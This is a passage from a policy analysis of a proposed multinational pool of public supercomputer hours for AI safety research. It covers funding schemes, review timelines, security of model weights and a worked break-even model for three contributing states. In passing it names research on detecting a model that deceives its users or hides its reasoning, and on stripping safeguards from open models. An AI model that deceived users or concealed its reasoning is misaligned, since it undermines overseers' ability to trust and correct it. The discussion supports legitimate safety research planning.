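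How much this hinders a team depends on the size of the model it wants to study. A model with 7 billion parameters fits on one GPU. At the speed assumed earlier for Playground projects, training 100 variants of it on 50 million tokens each takes about 470 GPU-hours, or five days on four GPUs. A team could use these variants to test whether unwanted behavior learned in one task spreads to others. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least ten 80-gigabyte GPUs just to hold it in memory. Compressing the parameters could make it fit on four, but the team would then be studying a slightly different model.

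It is less clear that more computing leads to better research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more computing received more citations. But strong groups attract both citations and GPUs, so the correlation doesn't show that the hardware caused the extra citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) based its conclusion on papers from leading conferences on language processing. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer.

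Some safety research hardly needs GPUs, and more supercomputer time would not solve its main resource problems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts on research with human participants in AI safety and ethics. The experts ranked lack of time as the biggest resource problem, followed by funding and access to participants.

The claim therefore holds for part of the field. A common pool would mainly help teams that want to experiment on large models or train many mid-sized ones, and that already have the staff to do it.

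### Whether states have hours to spare

The countries most likely to share hold a small part of the world's AI computing. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Running all year, these chips would deliver about 690 million GPU-hours. A pool of 12 million GPU-hours would use less than 2% of that, or about 6% of JUPITER's annual capacity.

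Governments don't control all of these chips, and the public machines are busy. The British government's Sovereign AI fund, which supports start-ups, received over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU-hours (Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026)). The *AI open access call* (2026) from UKRI, the UK's research funding agency, offered 8 million GPU-hours to be shared among all successful applicants. Start-ups may well have asked for more than they needed, but a minister who gave 5 million hours to a foreign pool would still have to explain why British companies could not have them.

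Canada may not have much supercomputer time to share yet. Applications to build a large public AI supercomputer there closed only in June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*.

Safety research has one advantage here, because some of it can use older machines. A team studying how an existing model produces its answers mostly needs enough memory to run it, and can usually wait longer for results. A state could offer hours on a machine in its fourth or fifth year, when companies training new models have moved to faster machines. The partners would have to agree in advance how much these hours are worth.

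The hours also have to be reliable. UKRI reserves the right to pause any project on its machines for urgent national needs. If a state kept that right over hours it had given to a pool, a team abroad could lose its computing time halfway through an experiment. The state should at least have to replace the hours later.

### Whether states would share them

PRACE's free-rider problem suggests that states want something in return for the computing time they contribute, and EuroHPC's formula gives them a fixed share. Current national AI programmes go further and reserve almost all their computing time for domestic use. Projects on the British machines must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The planned Canadian machine is for Canadian researchers and innovators.

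The American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), also serves users in its own country. It combines computing, data and models from public bodies and companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent (GovExec, 2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators used it in its first two and a half years. Its goals include AI interpretability, security and trust, so a safety researcher at an American university has a good case for applying. The UK's open access call does not list AI safety among its priority areas.

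Attempts to share computing across borders have moved slowly. Britain and Canada signed a memorandum in January 2024, the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), agreeing to explore giving researchers and companies access to AI computing. Twenty-one months later, in November 2025, Canada's national research computing organisation and EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's computing centre, signed a second statement of intent, a memorandum to build on the first (EPCC (2025)).

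Governments have found it easier to share money. The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It is led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The projects were in eight countries, and the funders included public bodies from Canada and Australia as well as AI companies and charities (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

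Canada's cash contribution appears to follow the principle of fair return. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, selected four projects through its own national programme and gave them $165,000 (presumably each) for one year, along with computing and expert support. If the teams are in Canada, the money stays there while the coalition shares its expertise.

States also have a reason to hold back that didn't apply to most research under PRACE. If a team in Toronto finds a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, every country benefits, including those that gave no hours. Guaranteeing contributors a share of machine time doesn't change that. But a contributing state does gain people at home who know how to test advanced models, and a government that has to regulate AI may value them more than the hours.

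### Choosing projects before they go out of date

EuroHPC's four-month Regular review is probably too slow for research on current models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are largely in software, so the figure is only a rough guide to general progress. If the trend continues, time horizons will more than double during a single review.

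| Route | Time from application to access | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Regular, application ready just after a cut-off | Nearly 11 months | 8 times |
| EuroHPC Regular, application at the cut-off | About 4 months | 2.2 times |
| NAIRR | 6 to 11 weeks | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| UK open access call | 38 days at the earliest | 1.3 times |
| EuroHPC AI for Science, application at the cut-off | 1 month | 1.2 times |

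The NAIRR figure follows from its monthly schedule. According to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, requests that arrive by the 15th get a decision by the end of the next month, and the proposal is three pages long. A safety pool could easily copy this process or EuroHPC's faster AI procedure.

Faster review solves only part of the problem, because the research also takes time. Over a 12-month project, the time horizon would grow about tenfold. A team that planned to test a particular model's ability to hide its reasoning might finish with results about a model nobody uses. The pool could reduce this risk by making six-month awards and letting teams switch to a newer model without applying again. Work on general methods, such as tools for tracing what happens inside a network, should stay useful for longer.

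UKRI reviews proposals quickly without a standing committee. Every applicant agrees to review up to five other proposals, and anyone who misses the deadline is disqualified. Applicants never score proposals that compete with their own. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers, funds the top tier first and uses a partial lottery where there are too few hours for every proposal. The lottery is sensible for proposals too close in quality to rank reliably.

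The method would be harder to use in a small field. If only 40 teams apply, many will know one another, and reviewers may recognise anonymous proposals or favour the approaches they use themselves. A few outside experts could check the scores for obvious bias, and the lottery gives unusual ideas some chance.

Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as safety research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks, but it also makes the model a better product. Sastry and colleagues call allocation a blunt tool because it relies on knowing in advance which projects will be beneficial. They want oversight of subsidised computing even when the users are universities and charities. A reviewer could ask what a project would contribute to safety that companies have no commercial reason to provide, and a separate expert could assess possible misuse.

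### Admitting foreign users

EuroHPC already admits users from dozens of countries under rules based mainly on where they work. A similar rule would probably be enough for experiments on open-weight models, whose learned parameters are public, because a foreign user would learn little from the machine that isn't already available for anyone to download.

The main risk is that someone uses the hours to make a harmful model. An award of 200,000 GPU-hours is too small to train a frontier model. At 125 trillion calculations a second per GPU, it amounts to 9 × 10²² calculations, less than 1% of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. But it is far more than a team would need to remove the safeguards from an existing open model or train one to write malicious software. The centre would therefore have to know what each team plans to do and be able to stop its jobs. UKRI's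 application form has a section on research security, which a common pool could adapt.

Membership could also have tiers. Petropoulos and colleagues would give full members votes and access to the more sensitive models, and limit partial members to less sensitive work. In a shared pool of computing hours, a new country could start with projects on open models and qualify for more sensitive ones later. A second tier would add paperwork, and for the first few years the pool might do better to exclude sensitive work altogether.

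### Where the European model doesn't fit

EuroHPC has a common budget, and a court can enforce its agreements. A pool that included the UK, Canada and Japan would have neither unless its members created them. If Canada's researchers used 2 million hours on British supercomputers and Canada then failed to provide its own hours, the UK could complain or stop contributing time, but it probably couldn't sue.

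CERN solved this with a treaty that, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, commits members to at least seven years of funding. Such a treaty takes years to negotiate, so states could instead run the pool through EuroHPC, which Britain, Switzerland and Canada have already joined. That would leave out the United States, where the leading Western AI companies are based. Without a treaty or EuroHPC, the best protection is to start small. Sastry and colleagues suggest that members of a joint AI project increase their investments step by step, each in response to the others, so that no member loses much if a partner pulls out.

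The weights of the leading commercial models are a harder problem because they are secret. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company met level three, which requires the ability to stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees. A university supercomputer with thousands of users is unlikely to do better. No company would voluntarily put its best model on such a machine, and a state would be reckless to ask it to.

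The pool would therefore be limited mainly to open models. Abecassis and colleagues put these about three months behind the best closed models on some capabilities and more than six months behind overall. At METR's rate of progress, a three-month lead gives the closed models a time horizon 1.8 times as long, and a six-month lead 3.2 times. Open models are close enough for much research on how models work or how safeguards fail, but studying them reveals little about whether one company's newest model is safe.

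To study that model, researchers need access from the company more than they need GPUs, because the company runs the model on its own machines and outsiders send it questions through an interface called an API. They may also need permission to make thousands of requests that would normally get an account banned, or to see the model's full reasoning. A grant of a million GPU-hours on a supercomputer in Finland would not provide any of this. The UK AI Security Institute's own staff have priority access to leading models, but the institute can't pass that access on as easily as a computing centre can open an account. According to Brundage, nobody has yet solved the problem of how sceptical outsiders could verify a system's safety without weakening its security.

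The pool could not simply copy EuroHPC's open science requirement, because a team that finds a way to make many models explain how to produce a dangerous virus should not publish the details. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish once there is a fix. That works for a model behind an API, but nobody can fix every copy of an open model that people have already downloaded.

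Secrecy also weakens the argument for awarding hours purely by merit, because that argument assumes that countries whose researchers win nothing can still read the results. If the most important results are confidential, those countries have paid for research they can't use. The pool could require teams to send these results privately to the government AI safety institutes of all contributing states. Each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak, so the partners would have to trust one another more than PRACE's members needed to.

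### Cash, cloud credits and open national programmes

Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer giving people cash to giving them goods. The Alignment Project's grants illustrate the advantage, because a team can divide the money as it likes. The average grant is about £450,000. A team that spends half of that on staff and the rest on GPU time at €2 an hour gets roughly 130,000 GPU-hours. If its work needs a commercial model, it can buy API access instead.

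One strong argument for public hours is their low price. At LUMI's cost of about €0.42 per GPU-hour, €1 million pays for 2.4 million hours, while at €2 per GPU-hour it pays for 500,000. A project that needs a lot of computing and little else therefore gets far more for its money on a public machine. The saving is real only if the state doesn't turn away equally valuable research to provide those hours.

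| Scheme | What a team gets | Open to foreign teams? | Covers access to closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (first round) | £50,000 to £1 million, with cloud and API credits available | Yes | Yes |
| UK cloud access call | Cloud credits worth up to £400,000 | No | Unclear |
| UK open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | No | No |
| NAIRR | Computing, data or models for about 3 or 12 months | No | For models its partners provide |
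| Common pool of hours | GPU-hours | Yes | No |

Cloud credits avoid many of the difficulties of a pool. The provider creates the accounts, the credits are valued in money, and nobody has to compare British GPUs with Finnish ones. Credits can also be arranged quickly. The UK government's *Cloud access call*, for small and medium-sized companies, was open for one week in July 2026, with projects due to be set up in August. When the government launched the Alignment Project, it announced up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business. The full amount would buy nearly 3 million GPU-hours at €2 an hour.

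The drawback is that researchers depend on companies with a stake in the results. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, and both companies support the Alignment Project, along with OpenAI and Microsoft. There's no evidence that they have influenced the research. Still, a team whose findings embarrass a major AI company might prefer not to rely on that company's investor for its next allocation. Hours on a public machine would give the team some independence.

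Grants and credits also depend on funders deciding to pay again. In February 2026 the UK government expected the Alignment Project's second round to open that summer. The project's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A state that has already built a supercomputer can promise several years of computing time more easily than a ministry can promise several years of funding.

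The simplest alternative is for countries to open their existing programmes to one another's safety researchers. If the UK had set aside 10% of its 8-million-GPU-hour call for projects led from Canada, four teams could have received 200,000 GPU-hours each. Canada could do the same for UK-led projects once its new machine opens. The two governments would need to relax their residence rules and agree on security checks, but they would not need to create a new organisation.

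That matters because organisations are expensive to run. The American government is paying $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for a centre to coordinate NAIRR, not including the main machines. NAIRR is much larger than a safety pool would be. But 12 million GPU-hours are worth only about €5 million at LUMI's cost, so a pool with its own portal, support staff and committees could spend more on administration than on computing. The pool would therefore have to use an existing programme's staff and application system.

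### A pool of three states

Suppose states A, B and C give 5, 3 and 1 million GPU-hours a year, a common fund buys another 3 million, and, for simplicity, all the hours are equally useful. The pool has 12 million hours, enough for 60 projects of 200,000 hours each.

If reviewers award all 12 million hours by merit, state A breaks even when its researchers win 5 million, or 41.7%. B needs 25% and C needs 8.3%. Under a second rule, each state first gets back half the hours it contributed, for its own safety researchers. That returns 4.5 million hours and leaves 7.5 million for the competition. A has already recovered 2.5 million, so it needs to win another 2.5 million, or 33.3% of what remains. B needs 20% and C needs 6.7%.

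The last three rows of the table assume that A's and B's researchers each win 30% of the computing time awarded by competition, C's win 10%, and the remaining 30% goes to countries that have no suitable machine and take part free.

| | A | B | C | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours given (millions) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Share needed to break even, merit alone | 41.7% | 25% | 8.3% | – |
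| Share needed to break even, half returned | 33.3% | 20% | 6.7% | – |
| Share won | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Hours received, merit alone (millions) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Hours received, half returned (millions) | 4.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

With awards by merit alone, country A loses 1.4 million hours a year. If half the hours first go back to the contributing countries, it loses 250,000, worth about €105,000 at LUMI's cost. Its government might accept that loss in exchange for access to other kinds of machine and a say in the programme. The hours that this change gives A, B and C all come from the other countries, whose researchers get 1.35 million fewer. A gets 1.15 million of them, B gets 150,000 and C gets 50,000.

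Returning half the hours also halves the number a state loses when it gives more, whatever share its researchers win. If A adds a million hours under the merit rule, its researchers win back 300,000 and it loses 700,000. With half returned, it gets 500,000 back directly and its researchers win 150,000 of the rest, so it loses 350,000.

The main benefit for C is less risk. Under the merit rule, its researchers must win five projects of 200,000 hours to recover the million hours it contributes, and in a bad year they might win one or none. If it gets half back automatically, it has 500,000 hours whatever the reviewers decide. Small countries with only a few safety groups would probably find it hard to join without a similar guarantee.

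But a guaranteed return is not enough to stop free riding. If A left the pool but its researchers could still apply and win 30%, it would have 6.5 million hours (its own 5 million plus 1.5 million from the pool), compared with 4.75 million as a member. The pool therefore also needs an eligibility rule. It could admit countries without a suitable machine free of charge and require the others to contribute before their researchers can lead a project.

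The common fund makes all of this easier because its 3 million hours can go to researchers in other countries without any contributor losing. If the fund bought no hours, A, B and C would together need 100% of the time to break even, so every hour that went to an outsider would be a loss for one of them. Buying the 3 million hours would cost about €1.3 million at LUMI's hourly cost, or €6 million at €2 an hour. The £5.6 million that OpenAI pledged to the Alignment Project would roughly cover the higher figure, but a company that paid for hours should have no part in choosing the projects.

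Returning hours has a scientific drawback. A's 2.5 million returned hours are enough for twelve or thirteen projects, and A may not have that many good ones. It could then support weak projects or quietly use the time for something else, such as training commercial models. The agreement should limit the returned hours to safety research, and any hours that A hasn't allocated after six months should go to the competition.

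States could also get back a share other than half. If they got everything back, they would risk nothing, but the competition would have only the fund's 3 million hours and the states would hardly be sharing. Half seems a reasonable starting point because it brings the largest contributor close to breaking even and still leaves most of the pool open to competition. The partners could begin with a tenth of the amounts, or 1.2 million hours in total including the fund's. That would support six projects in the first year, and no state would risk more than 500,000 hours if the others failed to deliver.
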